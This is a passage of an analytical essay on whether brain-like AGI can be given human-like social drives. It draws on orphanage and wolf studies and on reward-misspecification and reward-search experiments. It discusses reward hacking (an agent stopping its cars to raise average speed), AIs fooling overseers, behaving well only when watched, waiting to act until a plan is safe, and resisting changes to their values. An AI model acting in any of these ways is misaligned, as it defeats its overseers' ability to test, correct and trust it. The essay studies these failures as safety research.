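Deprivation can damage social behaviour in children who inherited ordinary drives. The best evidence comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project. In 2000, Romania had many young children in bleak orphanages and almost no foster care, so researchers set up foster homes. They randomly assigned 68 children aged 6 to 31 months to foster care and left 68 others in the usual care. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups is very probably an effect of foster care and not of the children's genes.

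*Placement in foster care enhances quality of attachment among young institutionalized children* (Anna Smyke and colleagues, 2010) measured the children's attachment to their caregivers at age three and a half. About 49% of the foster children had a secure attachment, compared with 18% of those in usual care and 65% of local children who had never lived in an institution. *High-quality foster care mitigates callous-unemotional traits following early deprivation in boys* (Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues, 2015) assessed the children again at age 12. Those who had lived in institutions were more callous than those who hadn't. Boys sent to foster care were less callous than boys left in usual care, but foster care made no difference for girls. Many children in the usual-care group had moved to families by then, so the comparison probably understates the harm of institutional care.

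These results count against any view that innate drives alone determine how a person turns out, including Byrnes's working assumption that childhood makes no lasting difference, though he makes an exception for the worst orphanages. The results are still consistent with people having innate drives. The foster children recovered because something in them responded to a person who held them and came when they cried.

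### Wolves raised by people

Hand-raising another species tests more directly whether affection can replace the right drives. *Attachment to humans* (Topál et al., 2005) compared 13 wolf pups with 11 dog puppies, all hand-raised from their first days. At 16 weeks, each animal spent a few minutes in an unfamiliar room with its carer and with a stranger. The dogs clearly favoured the carer, while the wolves hardly distinguished between the two.

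Later work found the opposite. Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues raised 10 wolves and 12 dogs under the same conditions for *Human-directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation for human–dog attachment bonds* (2022). At 23 weeks, the wolves preferred a familiar person to a stranger about as strongly as the dogs did. These animals were older than those in the earlier work and the procedures differed, so both results could be right. Still, human contact alone doesn't make wolves behave like dogs. In *Cooperative communication with humans evolved to emerge early in domestic dogs* (2021), Hannah Salomons and colleagues found that dog puppies were 30 times as likely as wolf puppies to approach a stranger, even though the wolves had had more human contact. Both species may easily form affection for a familiar person, but friendliness to people in general, which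 is closer to what anyone would want from an AI, seems to depend much more on breeding.

### Sensitivity and redundancy

This evidence supports innate social drives quite strongly, at least in rodents. It is much less clear how exact those drives have to be, partly because sensitivity is easy to confuse with redundancy. Sensitivity is how much behaviour changes when a working part changes a little, and redundancy is whether something else can do the part's job when it fails. Voles that bond without oxytocin receptors are evidence of redundancy, but their bonding might still be sensitive to errors in whatever replaces those receptors. It might also collapse if researchers removed the vasopressin receptor as well.

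Evolution favored backups because mutations constantly break genes, and animals whose young died whenever one gene failed left fewer descendants. Each arrangement also had to work in millions of animals, through droughts, infections and poor mothering. Old mechanisms often stayed in place beside new ones. And because brains grow, a missing part can affect a brain early enough for other parts to develop differently.

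A programmer works in nearly the opposite way. Good code usually does each job in one place, and a programmer who found two pieces of code for the same job would probably delete one. Byrnes wants to keep only two of the human social drives. He says one circuit produces both, so if that circuit failed, both drives would fail.

Engineers can add backups on purpose, as they do in aircraft, but a backup helps only if it fails for different reasons. Suppose an AI has two drives against hurting people, and each fails to respond in 10% of cases. If the failures are independent, both drives fail in 1% of cases. But if both rely on the same person detector, and the detector alone causes failures in 5% of cases, both drives fail in about 5.3% of cases. The second drive then prevents a little under half of the first one's failures instead of nine-tenths. If the detector always misses a particular person,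 the second drive gives that person no added protection. Two circuits that evolved separately, for different purposes, are less likely to share a flaw like this.

Redundancy also hides damage. The voles without oxytocin receptors seemed normal after a week together, and researchers found what the animals had lost only by testing them after a few hours, with strangers and with friends.

### What people with unusual drives still have

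Most people with psychopathic traits never kill anyone, and some hold down jobs and marriages. This offers little reassurance about an AI with faulty social drives, because even the most callous person is human in other respects.

His body gets tired, hurt and old. He can't copy himself or work for a week without sleep, and prison is a threat to him. He enjoys food, sex and company, which other people can supply or withhold, so he has reasons to get along with them. He also grew up among people, speaks their language and has picked up many of their habits without deciding to. In Byrnes's view, he still has some social drives, however unusual. An AI that maximised a bank balance might share none of these traits.

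Most importantly, he is much weaker than everyone else combined. Other people can compare notes about him, refuse to deal with him or call the police. That may explain his good conduct as much as anything in his brain does, and people could do far less about an AI that was smarter than them and ran as thousands of copies.

The crimes of psychopathic people are also an imperfect guide to how a brain-like AI might behave. Many of those crimes are impulsive, and researchers often find their subjects in prisons, which overrepresent people careless enough to get caught. A capable AI needn't be impulsive. It might cause less trouble from day to day than a psychopathic person, because it could wait until causing trouble was safe for it.

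## What experiments with slightly wrong rewards show

Experimenters can change one part of a program's reward and leave the rest alone, whereas nobody can halve a child's compassion without changing anything else about the child. It's also possible to calculate how much harm a particular error in the reward should do.

Suppose an AI has ten units of some resource to divide between two things people value, x and y. The true value of a division is √x + √y. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the first unit of either thing is worth more than the tenth. The true value is highest, at about 4.47, when each gets five units. Now suppose the designer gives y the wrong weight, w, so that the AI maximises √x + w√y.

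| Weight on y | x | y | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | none |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.47 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | 23% |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 29% |

Halving the weight on y reduces the value achieved by only 5%. As the AI takes units away from y, each remaining unit becomes more valuable, so even at half weight the AI soon has a reason to stop. Omitting y reduces the value by 29%, because the AI never has a reason to stop. The damage grows gradually between these two errors, and a weight ten times too small already does most of the damage of an omission.

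Without diminishing returns, the same error can do far more harm, or none. If the true value is 2x + 3y, putting all ten units into y is best and yields 30. An AI with half the correct weight on y maximises 2x + 1.5y, so it puts everything into x and achieves only 20. But if the true value were 2x + 5y, halving the weight on y would change nothing, because 2.5 is still more than 2. A wrong weight does no harm until the error is large enough to change which weight is higher, and then the AI puts all the units into the worse option.

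Zador called the usual weighted sum of objectives brittle, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) warns that one objective often comes to dominate the learning. Giving each objective diminishing returns would make that less likely.

### What an omission can cost

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can tell a robot about only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. It gives no weight to the unmentioned attributes, so it keeps taking resources from them. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute will be at its minimum.

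The damage therefore depends on how low that minimum is. In the first example, y couldn't fall below zero, which limited the loss to 29%. If y can become negative, as people's well-being perhaps can, and the true value is √x + y, the best division is worth 10.25. An AI that gives y half its correct weight chooses x = 1 and y = 9, which is worth 10, a loss of about 2%. An AI that ignores y keeps raising x until y reaches its minimum. If y can fall to −90, x rises to 100 and the true value is −80. If y can fall to −990, the true value is about −958.

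Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers any incomplete objective that increases with each attribute it mentions. A robot that optimises such an objective for long enough will push true value below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, a big enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Mathematically, the set of possible states above any given level of value must be compact.) Diminishing returns help to satisfy the second condition, because the robot's gains in the mentioned attributes are worth less and less while its losses elsewhere keep growing. Diminishing returns can therefore make an omission worse, even though they make a wrong weight less harmful.

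Early results can be misleading. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but they include only two of these in the objective. Whichever two they choose, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started.

The theorem no longer applies if the robot can leave the unmentioned attributes as they are, or if people keep revising its objective. Leaving those attributes alone is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of them. Revising the objective works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't hinder them.

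The theorem also concerns what a robot optimises, which in a brain-like AGI is its learned values, not its drives. An AI with no drive for honesty might still learn to value it through Approval Reward, as Bob learned to value knowledge of wine. Omitting a drive is disastrous in this way only if nothing else leads the AI to value what that drive would have promoted.

### More capable agents with the same wrong reward

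Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether a wrong reward does more harm as an agent becomes more capable. They wrote nine wrong rewards for four simulations, which involved traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin for a diabetic patient and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each wrong reward and scored them on the true one. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

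Four of the nine rewards included the right considerations but with a wrong weight, and only one of these made larger networks score worse on the true reward. The other five measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered only part of the road, and four of them made larger networks score worse. This pattern fits the invented example, but nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and no common scale exists for comparing the size of a wrong weight with that of an omission.

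In four of the five harmful cases, performance on the true reward fell abruptly at a certain network size. In one, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars, although the designers wanted short journeys. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones learned to stop their own cars on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway never had to slow down.

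Stopping can earn more reward than merging when the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 28 metres per second. If it stays stopped and never joins, the other 20 travel at 30, and the average over all 21 is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6.

A programmer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong. The two rewards went up and down together in most of the cases Pan and colleagues tested, including some where larger networks did harm. A high correlation between them therefore isn't much reassurance, because it describes only the situations the agent has met so far, and a more capable agent finds others. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, names over-simplified reward functions as a possible key factor in such failures.

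Greater capability didn't always hurt performance on the true reward. In *Riverraid*, one wrong reward rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, when the true aim was a high score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Another wrong reward penalized jerky flying too little. Under it, a larger network did no harm, but longer training improved performance on the true reward at first and then made it worse.

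That last result counts somewhat against Turner's view that agents tend to keep the goals they learn early. If the agent had come to value smooth flying while the two rewards still agreed, it didn't keep that value. But Turner thinks a more sophisticated agent would try to avoid further training, and this agent had no way to do that.

### Needs that an agent can reset

More recent experiments have tested drives that, like hunger, stop giving reward once the agent has satisfied them. This should protect against some errors, since an agent can't gain very much by exploiting a limited reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether it does.

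The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. It earned a reward for reaching the goal, but it also had three needs: to see new things, pick up objects and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly, and the agent earned a reward when it reduced the sum of their squares. That sum started at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, so no agent could earn more than 0.75 from its needs in one attempt. In some runs the agent also had an action that set all three needs to zero, like a drug that takes away hunger.

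Of 80 agents trained without the reset action, 71 learned the task, compared with 2 of 80 trained with it. Reaching the goal was still the best strategy under this reward. An agent that failed could earn at most 0.75, while one that used the reset once or twice and then reached the goal could earn at least 1.46. The agents didn't learn to rely on the reset either. At the slower of two growth rates, they used it less often than an agent choosing at random would have.

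A likely reason is that the reset removed the rewards they would have learned from. At the start, picking up the key earns a reward of 0.5², or 0.25. In the runs with slow growth, a need rises by 1/160 per step, so 16 steps after a reset it is only 0.1 and the reward is 0.01. An agent that keeps pressing the reset, even by accident, gets almost no reward for picking up the key.

Penalizing the agent for each reset solved the problem if the penalty was large enough. Three of 20 agents learned the task with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 learned it with a penalty of 0.1.

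How fast the needs grew also mattered, even without a reset action. Some agents repeatedly picked up and dropped the key because each pick-up relieved a need. None of 20 agents did this when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 4 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40, and 18 at 1/30.

But in a second task with a key and a door, almost every agent had given this up by the end of training, at every speed Metoyer tried. In the first task, no agent ended up doing it when Metoyer switched off a routine step that rescales the learning signal. So how exact the growth rate had to be depended on the task and on a technical setting that people wouldn't normally think of as part of the agent's values.

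Metoyer recorded predictions in advance, and 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, including a formula for when agents would start the pick-up-and-drop routine. The reward had only three needs and the world was tiny, yet the reward's designer couldn't reliably predict the behavior it would produce.

### Rewards found by search

Designers could let a computer find the reward function instead of writing it themselves. According to *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), Ackley and Littman tried an early version of this in 1991. Their simulated agents inherited reward functions with mutations, so evolution could improve what the agents found rewarding as well as how they behaved.

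In 2009 Singh, Lewis and Barto generalised the idea. A designer chooses a measure of success, lets an agent learn under each of many reward functions, and keeps the reward function whose agent succeeds most. The best reward function can differ from the measure of success. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) explains that a limited learner may do badly at a task if it tries to maximise the task's own reward, and may need a different reward to learn it. For example, a child who gets credit only for winning at chess will learn slowly. Credit for capturing pieces helps, even though capturing pieces isn't the aim of the game.

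For example, in the key-and-door task, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal learned the task in 11 of 20 runs. Agents that also had the three needs, and no reset, learned it in all 20.

A drive that differs from what its designer wants isn't necessarily an error, since it may help some learners. In chess, a reward for captures that helps a beginner could mislead a master, who sometimes has to give up a piece to win. Human drives may also depend on the kind of learner they evolved in, one that lives for some decades, forgets a lot and thinks at human speed. An engineer who copied them exactly into a much faster mind might get different results.

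Evolution also set the details of human drives, such as the target levels for bodily needs. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that theories which derive reward from bodily needs rely on evolution to explain those levels. An engineer has to set them somehow, for example by running a search.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for drives based on four simple events: seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing something. Three numbers described each drive, twelve in all. Half of the 240 candidates came from random sampling, and the other half from a method that gradually concentrates on the most promising region. The search and the re-testing of the best candidates took 1,560 training runs.

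The reward that the second method selected helped on a task that had not been used to select it. Four of 20 agents learned that task, compared with none of 20 that had only the task's own reward. But all 20 agents learned it with a reward written by someone who knew what mattered in the task. Like the selected reward, the hand-written one encouraged agents to see new things, but otherwise it rewarded only picking up a key and opening the locked door.

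On the tasks used for the search, random sampling did about as well as the more sophisticated method. Metoyer suggests that only a few yes-or-no choices mattered much, such as whether picking things up earned a reward or a penalty, and that about one random candidate in sixteen would get them all right. If so, the exact strength of each drive wasn't important as long as its direction was right, which would be good news for an engineer. But Metoyer came up with this explanation after the experiment and hasn't tested it.

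Metoyer then gave the agents a free reset, which hadn't existed during the search. The number that learned the key-and-door task fell from 20 of 20 to 4. The search hadn't selected against drives with this weakness, because the weakness had never hurt a candidate's performance.

### Would social drives evolve again?

If evolution gave humans compassion by selecting among social animals, perhaps engineers could put many artificial agents in a simulated society and wait for compassion to emerge, without having to understand the human circuits behind it.

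Byrnes thinks this is possible but would bet against it, mainly because of the cost. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, also describes near-exhaustive searches for reward functions as very time-consuming. A search reported in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered 312,130 reward functions in each of two small environments, and measured success only by how much time an agent spent at its food.

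A brain-like AGI would need a whole upbringing for each candidate. If an upbringing took only a week, as it might for a mind running a thousand times as fast as ours, 1,560 in a row would take 30 years. Engineers could run many at once if they had enough computers. But 1,560 runs were enough for twelve settings in a toy world, and human social drives presumably involve many more settings.

The cost might fall, but a more lasting difficulty is that selection would favour any drives that help agents succeed in the simulated society, not just compassion. Spite and the urge to dominate also evolved in social animals. Even closely related species, such as prairie voles and meadow voles, can end up with different social motives. Engineers would have to recreate the conditions that made humans kind, and nobody has a reliable list of them. Small groups, long childhoods and neighbours who could retaliate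 may all have mattered.

The agents might also become kind to the wrong beings. A drive that evolved among artificial agents would respond to whatever those agents used to recognize each other. Because humans wouldn't have been there when the drive evolved, an agent could care deeply about its own kind without caring about our welfare.

The simulation would also leave things out, just as Metoyer's search left out the reset. An agent in a society of equals never has the chance to drug everyone or rewrite their opinions. Like human evolution, selection in the simulation could produce agents that were kind while nobody could do such things, but it couldn't favour those that would stay kind once such things became possible.

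### Tests of artificial needs and artificial kindness

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes tests of biological and social drives that put agents in a 5-by-5 grid with food. In the simplest test, more food was always better, and one standard learning method scored 19.9, as good as a set of hand-written rules. In another test, agents lost points for having either too little food or too much. The hand-written rules scored 8.2, while an agent that moved at random scored about −91. None of the standard learning methods did noticeably better than the random agent, even after a million steps of practice.

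Here the reward was right, but the learning failed. When the layout of the grid stayed the same throughout, the best method's score improved to about −73, which is still poor. The agents could learn to get more of something but could hardly learn to stop when they had enough, so giving an AI a drive with a target level doesn't guarantee that it will stop there.

Pihlakas also tested sharing. Two agents needed the same food, only one could eat at a time, and each gained points whenever it let the other eat. With changing layouts, the trained agents scored between −90 and −82, compared with −87 for random movement and 41.5 for hand-written rules. In a fixed layout, the best trained agent scored close to zero. An agent may score badly on this test because it hasn't learned to feed itself, rather than because it has trouble sharing.

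The scoring for this test also shows how easily a designer can leave something out, because it has no penalty for eating too much. An agent that learned it perfectly would have no reason to stop letting its companion eat once the companion had had enough. This omission is harmless in a grid, but it is the same kind of mistake as rewarding only people's pleasure, which led to the heroin drips.

Language models have similar trouble with two needs at once. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep quantities near their targets for 100 steps. Both models mostly managed this with one quantity. With two, they often did well for a while and then began to increase one without limit and neglect the other, even though their rewards showed that this was bad. In one trial, GPT-4o mini ended up almost 11,000 units above a target after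 adding ever larger amounts.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models fall back on maximising a single thing, or that they copy the pattern of their own recent actions. If copying is the cause, the result has little to do with drives, and a brain-like AGI might not have the same fault. Both models are also far weaker than today's best models.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) describes language models that shared a limited resource, some instructed to pursue their own interest and others everyone's welfare. GPT-4.1 Mini agents requested much more than they needed even when instructed to maximise total welfare. A cap on requests, hidden from the agents, nearly stopped this. An instruction differs from a drive, though, because a model interprets an instruction using what it has learned from human writing, whereas a reward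 shapes which goals an agent develops in the first place.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose rewarding an AI for people's long-term power, meaning their ability to pursue many different goals. This resembles Cannell's empowerment, with two additions. The measure gives more weight to a gain for someone with little power than to the same gain for someone with a lot, and the AI maximises it only "softly", meaning it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring option.

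The first addition limits the harm from undervaluing a person, as the square roots did for x and y. If x and y are two people's power and the AI undervalues the second person by half, it still leaves that person two units out of ten. With a straight-line sum, it could leave them nothing. An AI that failed to recognise the second person at all would leave them nothing in either case. Heitzig and Potham say only that such a measure might be safer than having an AI maximise people's utility directly.

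### From small grids to a brain-like AGI

The agents in these grids are a closer comparison to a brain-like AGI than language models are because, like the AGI, they start with random parameters and learn from reward, with no human writing to imitate.

But the agents in these experiments are much worse at planning than a brain-like AGI would be. The key-and-door agents learned by trial and error, and they never found a strategy that would have earned them more than twice as much reward. A brain-like AGI with a good model of the world could work out that strategy in advance, press the reset once or twice and go on to the goal. The key-and-door failure should therefore become rarer as agents get more capable, whereas the motorway failure appeared only once agents were capable enough. Testing a drive on a weak agent could make it look either better or worse than it is.

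The experiments also avoid the symbol grounding problem. Metoyer's software had direct access to whether the agent had picked up an object, and Pihlakas's had direct access to whether the other agent was eating. A brain-like AGI's reward function would have no such ready-made signal for whether somebody was suffering. These results show what can go wrong after the programmer has solved the grounding problem.

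In a small grid, the worst an agent can do is fail to reach the goal or go hungry, which limits the loss from omitting a consideration from the reward. In the real world that loss can be extremely large, and a capable AI has many more ways to cause it. This is a reason to expect omissions to do more harm outside the laboratory. A richer world would also give an AI more chances to learn good values indirectly, through friends or praise, but only if it had drives that responded to them.

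A more direct test would give a planning agent a working drive to care about others, then compare copies with the full drive, half of it, a tenth of it and none. The experimenters would repeat the comparison with more capable agents. If harm grew gradually as the drive weakened, as in the table at the start of this section, engineers could set the drive's strength approximately. If there was no harm until the drive fell to, say, 40%, and then harm rose sharply, they would need to know where that threshold was and whether it moved as the agents improved.

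## Whether errors in the drives could be found and corrected

Engineers rarely get a complicated machine right at the first attempt, so they build one, test it, see what goes wrong and try again. If this also works for drives, nobody has to know in advance how strong an AI's sympathy should be, because engineers can find out by testing.

### Build, test, adjust, repeat

A brain-like AGI would suit this method because its programmers could change a single number in the reward function, or train two copies identically except for one drive. They might also get many attempts. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes assumes that training such an AI from scratch will take so little computing power that developers can try again very quickly. If training took a week, a company could run about fifty rounds a year, with many candidates in each.

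The candidates would need to grow up somewhere they could do no damage. In *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (2022), Cannell proposes simulated worlds without computers, whose inhabitants have no easy way to learn that they live in a simulation. Designers would see which kinds of mind came to care about others, then keep and improve those designs. This is more practical for a brain-like AGI than for a language model, which has read about simulations and AI tests before anyone can test it. Designers could also make one agent all-powerful in its world and see how it treated everyone else, an experiment that nobody can run on people.

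Programmers could look inside the AI as well. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which Marblestone and Zador helped to write, lists several ways neuroscience might help. Researchers might infer the brain's reward functions by comparing species or by working backwards from animals' behaviour. They might build detailed simulations of brains from maps of their wiring. They might also use neuroscientists' methods to work out what the internal parts of an AI represent, which is known as interpretability research. Many of these proposals were still at an early stage in 2024.

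Both brain mapping and interpretability have advanced since then. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and over 500 million connections. A human brain is about a million times larger. The map also reveals little about drives, because the visual cortex belongs to the learning subsystem. The same year, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Three teams succeeded, but the fourth failed when it could only talk to the model, without access to its internals or training data.

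Errors in a brain-like AGI's values would be hard to find because the values would be stored among millions of unlabelled entries. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes imagines finding the pattern that stands for human flourishing and asks how anyone would know that it didn't stand for a person saying the words "human flourishing". Programmers could show the AI many scenes and record which ones activated the pattern. They would catch this mistake if they included a video of a miserable person saying the words, but they would miss any mistake they hadn't thought of. They would also have to repeat the inspection because the AI would keep learning.

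### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an AI behaves well in all of 3,000 independent tests. If it failed one time in a thousand, it would have only a 5% chance of passing them all, so its programmers can be fairly confident that it fails less often. But if it makes a million decisions a day after release, it could still fail hundreds of times a day.

This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real use. An AI raised in a world without computers would have to learn about ours before it could do much work here, and what it learned might change what it wanted. Its behaviour might also change abruptly as it became more capable, as happened with the agents described in the last section. An AI that suspected it was being tested could behave well in all 3,000 tests, whatever its values were.

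Cannell doubts that anyone could tell a selfish AI from an altruistic one by its words or actions while both are still gathering power. His test worlds would therefore reveal most about an agent that had already gained power and no longer needed anyone. The simulation would then have to be good enough to fool the agent at its most capable.

Trial and correction also requires that people survive the errors and can still act on them. A failure in a simulation might set the work back a week, but a failure after release might leave people unable to try again. There may also be little time for testing. Byrnes expects that once one group builds a brain-like AGI, others will follow within a year or two at most, and quite possibly within months. If each round took a week, a careful company would get about a dozen rounds in three months. He admits that his own plan doesn't yet include test procedures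 for checking each of its assumptions.

### Arguing from people

If tests can't settle the matter, perhaps evidence from human behaviour can, since people have the drives in question and most people are decent. Byrnes thinks this argument would be easy and reliable if the AI resembled people in every respect, because whatever is true of people would then be true of the AI.

A brain-like AGI will almost certainly differ from humans in more than its drives. It probably won't have a human body or grow up in a human community, it may think much faster, and it could have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a skull. Byrnes doesn't know whether greater intelligence would change what it wanted. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness among people. The mathematician Emmy Noether and William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, were both brilliant.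 Noether was, as far as Byrnes can tell, thoroughly good, but Shockley later campaigned for eugenics and was not good at all. Even if there were a link, Byrnes would hesitate to extend it far beyond the human range.

To vouch for an AI outside that range, engineers would need to understand exactly how drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings. They could then work out how a different body or childhood would change the result. Byrnes says this would take a whole textbook that nobody has written.

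They probably won't have all the drives either. Byrnes suggests that a realistic hope is to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of people's social intuitions and behaviour. Nobody would know what was in the rest. A safeguard that people rarely need would be especially easy to miss, because it contributes so little to everyday behaviour. Mother mice, for example, seem to have a second safeguard against killing pups, which became visible only when researchers destroyed the first.

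*NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that people wage war and favour their own kind, and recommends copying only selected human properties, such as the capacity to cooperate. This seems sensible, but every improvement on human nature makes the AI less like a person, so human behaviour becomes a weaker guide to what the AI will do.

These expectations may be too strict. Ali Minai, who studies neural networks and complex systems at the University of Cincinnati, argued in 2025 that natural intelligence should set the standard for how much alignment to expect. People don't usually demand proof that a new colleague will never lie or steal. By this standard, an AI with roughly human drives could be acceptable even if its values were somewhat flawed, as all people's values are.

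That standard seems reasonable for one AI of roughly human ability, but less so for many copies of it. Suppose 1% of people would betray their employer given a good enough chance. A company of 1,000 people then has about ten potential traitors, and 990 others who might stop them. If the company replaces its staff with 1,000 copies of an AI that has the same 1% chance of being treacherous, there is a 99% chance that it has no traitors and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are traitors, with nobody to stop them.

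### Honest when nobody can find out

Programmers would particularly like to know whether an AI that wants approval would stay honest once nobody could catch it lying. Byrnes has long gone back and forth on this, and he argues both sides again in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

The pessimist gives Byrnes's own honesty as one example. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures somebody catching him and feels ashamed. He can picture this only because it could happen. A superintelligence could make plans in which discovery was so unlikely that the thought of being caught would never arise, and then nothing would hold it back. On this view, the wish for approval makes people cooperate when they have similar amounts of power, because they can catch and shame one another. The pessimist adds that people tend to start behaving in strange or harmful ways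 when they are isolated for long or have unchecked power over others.

The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. This is weak evidence, because Lee's government detained opponents without trial, which hardly seems humble, and he still had to win elections and deal with stronger countries. The optimist also suggests that if people do need an occasional risk of being caught to stay good, engineers might find what creates that need and adjust it.

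The optimist's better argument rests on a closer look at Byrnes's feelings. He worries about people catching him in a lie even when they wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is confident that he is right, he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with somebody in public, even if it will annoy them and make them think less of him. So he doesn't seem to be afraid mainly of disapproval. He takes pride in being honest and correct, and hates to fail at this even in private.

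A commenter replied that being right may carry a faint expectation that other people will eventually agree. This is hard to rule out by introspection, because someone might have such an expectation without noticing it. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but he thinks they require a particular setup. His best candidate is pride that grows out of the AI's own desires.

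Testing may not settle the dispute. Suppose an AI would gain 2 points from a lie but lose 100 points in shame if the lie were discovered. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected shame is 5 points and the AI tells the truth. If the chance is 1%, the expected shame is 1 point and the AI lies. A second AI loses 3 points in pride whenever it lies, even if nobody finds out, so it never tells this lie. The two AIs behave identically in every test where they think the chance of discovery is above 2%.

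To tell whether an AI behaved well only because it feared discovery, the programmers would have to watch it while convincing it that nobody was watching. A simulated world with an all-powerful agent might convince an AI that knew nothing of simulations, but it would be much harder to convince one that had read about such tests. Byrnes warns that a ruthless AI that merely feared discovery would wait to act until it had a really good plan.

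### When to stop the learning

Programmers who found an error could correct the reward function and let the AI learn from the corrected version. They would then have to decide how long the AI should keep learning from it.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning facts from acquiring desires. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't change what a person wants, but trying a new activity and enjoying it makes them want to do it again. An AGI has to keep learning facts to be useful, but its programmers could in principle stop its desires from changing.

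The rule from the café example shows what programmers would gain and lose by stopping an AI's desires from changing. Suppose an AI has made ten honest reports for a reward of 1 each, so it values honest reporting at about 0.65. By mistake, its reward function gives a reward of 3 for fooling an overseer. If the AI's desires keep changing and it happens to fool the overseer three times, it will value this at about 0.81 and prefer it to honesty. If the programmers had stopped the changes after the tenth report, the value of fooling the overseer would have stayed at 0, however often it was rewarded. But so would the value of anything else the AI hadn't yet tried. If it later came across a new way to hurt people, it would value that at 0 too, even if its reward function contained a large penalty for it.

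Byrnes expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, so stopping early isn't enough. Programmers would have to block some changes and allow others.

The AI might make this choice for them by protecting the values it already has, as Turner expects. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become someone who craves cigarettes. An AI could similarly avoid experiences that would change its desires, whether those desires were good or bad. Byrnes thinks this resistance is likely but not inevitable, since people often welcome the ways their desires change with age.

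The main danger of stopping changes to the AI's desires is that those desires depend on concepts, which shift as the AI learns. Suppose it wants to be helpful, and it could persuade an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up his faith. Doing so would fit part of what "helpful" means and conflict with the rest. A person would consider the case from several angles, notice how each felt and gradually form an opinion. An AI whose desires no longer changed might choose more or less at random, or reject every option and do nothing.

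Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because they have the illusion that the phrase "human flourishing" applies easily to any situation. When they ask whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, they are really asking whether it seems good to them, and they answer using all their own moral feelings. An AI without those feelings could judge only by the associations it had learned.

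One reader doubted that the problem was so serious, because language models such as Claude already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes had already argued that such cases aren't truly unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet, which is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. The reader also argued that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, since for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. If this is roughly right, human drives and a lifetime of updating don't reliably make people compassionate even toward people they see suffering, and an AI with a copy of those drives might need centuries of argument as well.

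Researchers disagree about how bad each kind of failure would be. Most of those who worry that an AI will exploit errors in its reward expect an obvious catastrophe. If an AI's desires stop changing too soon, some expect human extinction, while others expect the AI to go wrong gradually or to produce a future that is good but could have been much better. Byrnes leans towards catastrophe in this case too, but says he has no crisp argument for it. A compromise might not be safe either, because the same AI could both exploit an error in its reward and misjudge a new situation.

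### What halting the updates can't do

For a while Byrnes thought that halting the updates might be part of what makes people kind. He imagined an all-powerful being called Omega, who offers to protect 100,000 people from HIV if you let him put a speck of dust in the eye of a distant alien. The offer gets worse each day, and by the tenth day Omega wants to destroy a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for your spouse. Nobody will ever find out. Byrnes would accept the first offer and refuse the last. But an AI that loses reward only when someone catches it would learn from each successful deal that harming others in secret brings reward.

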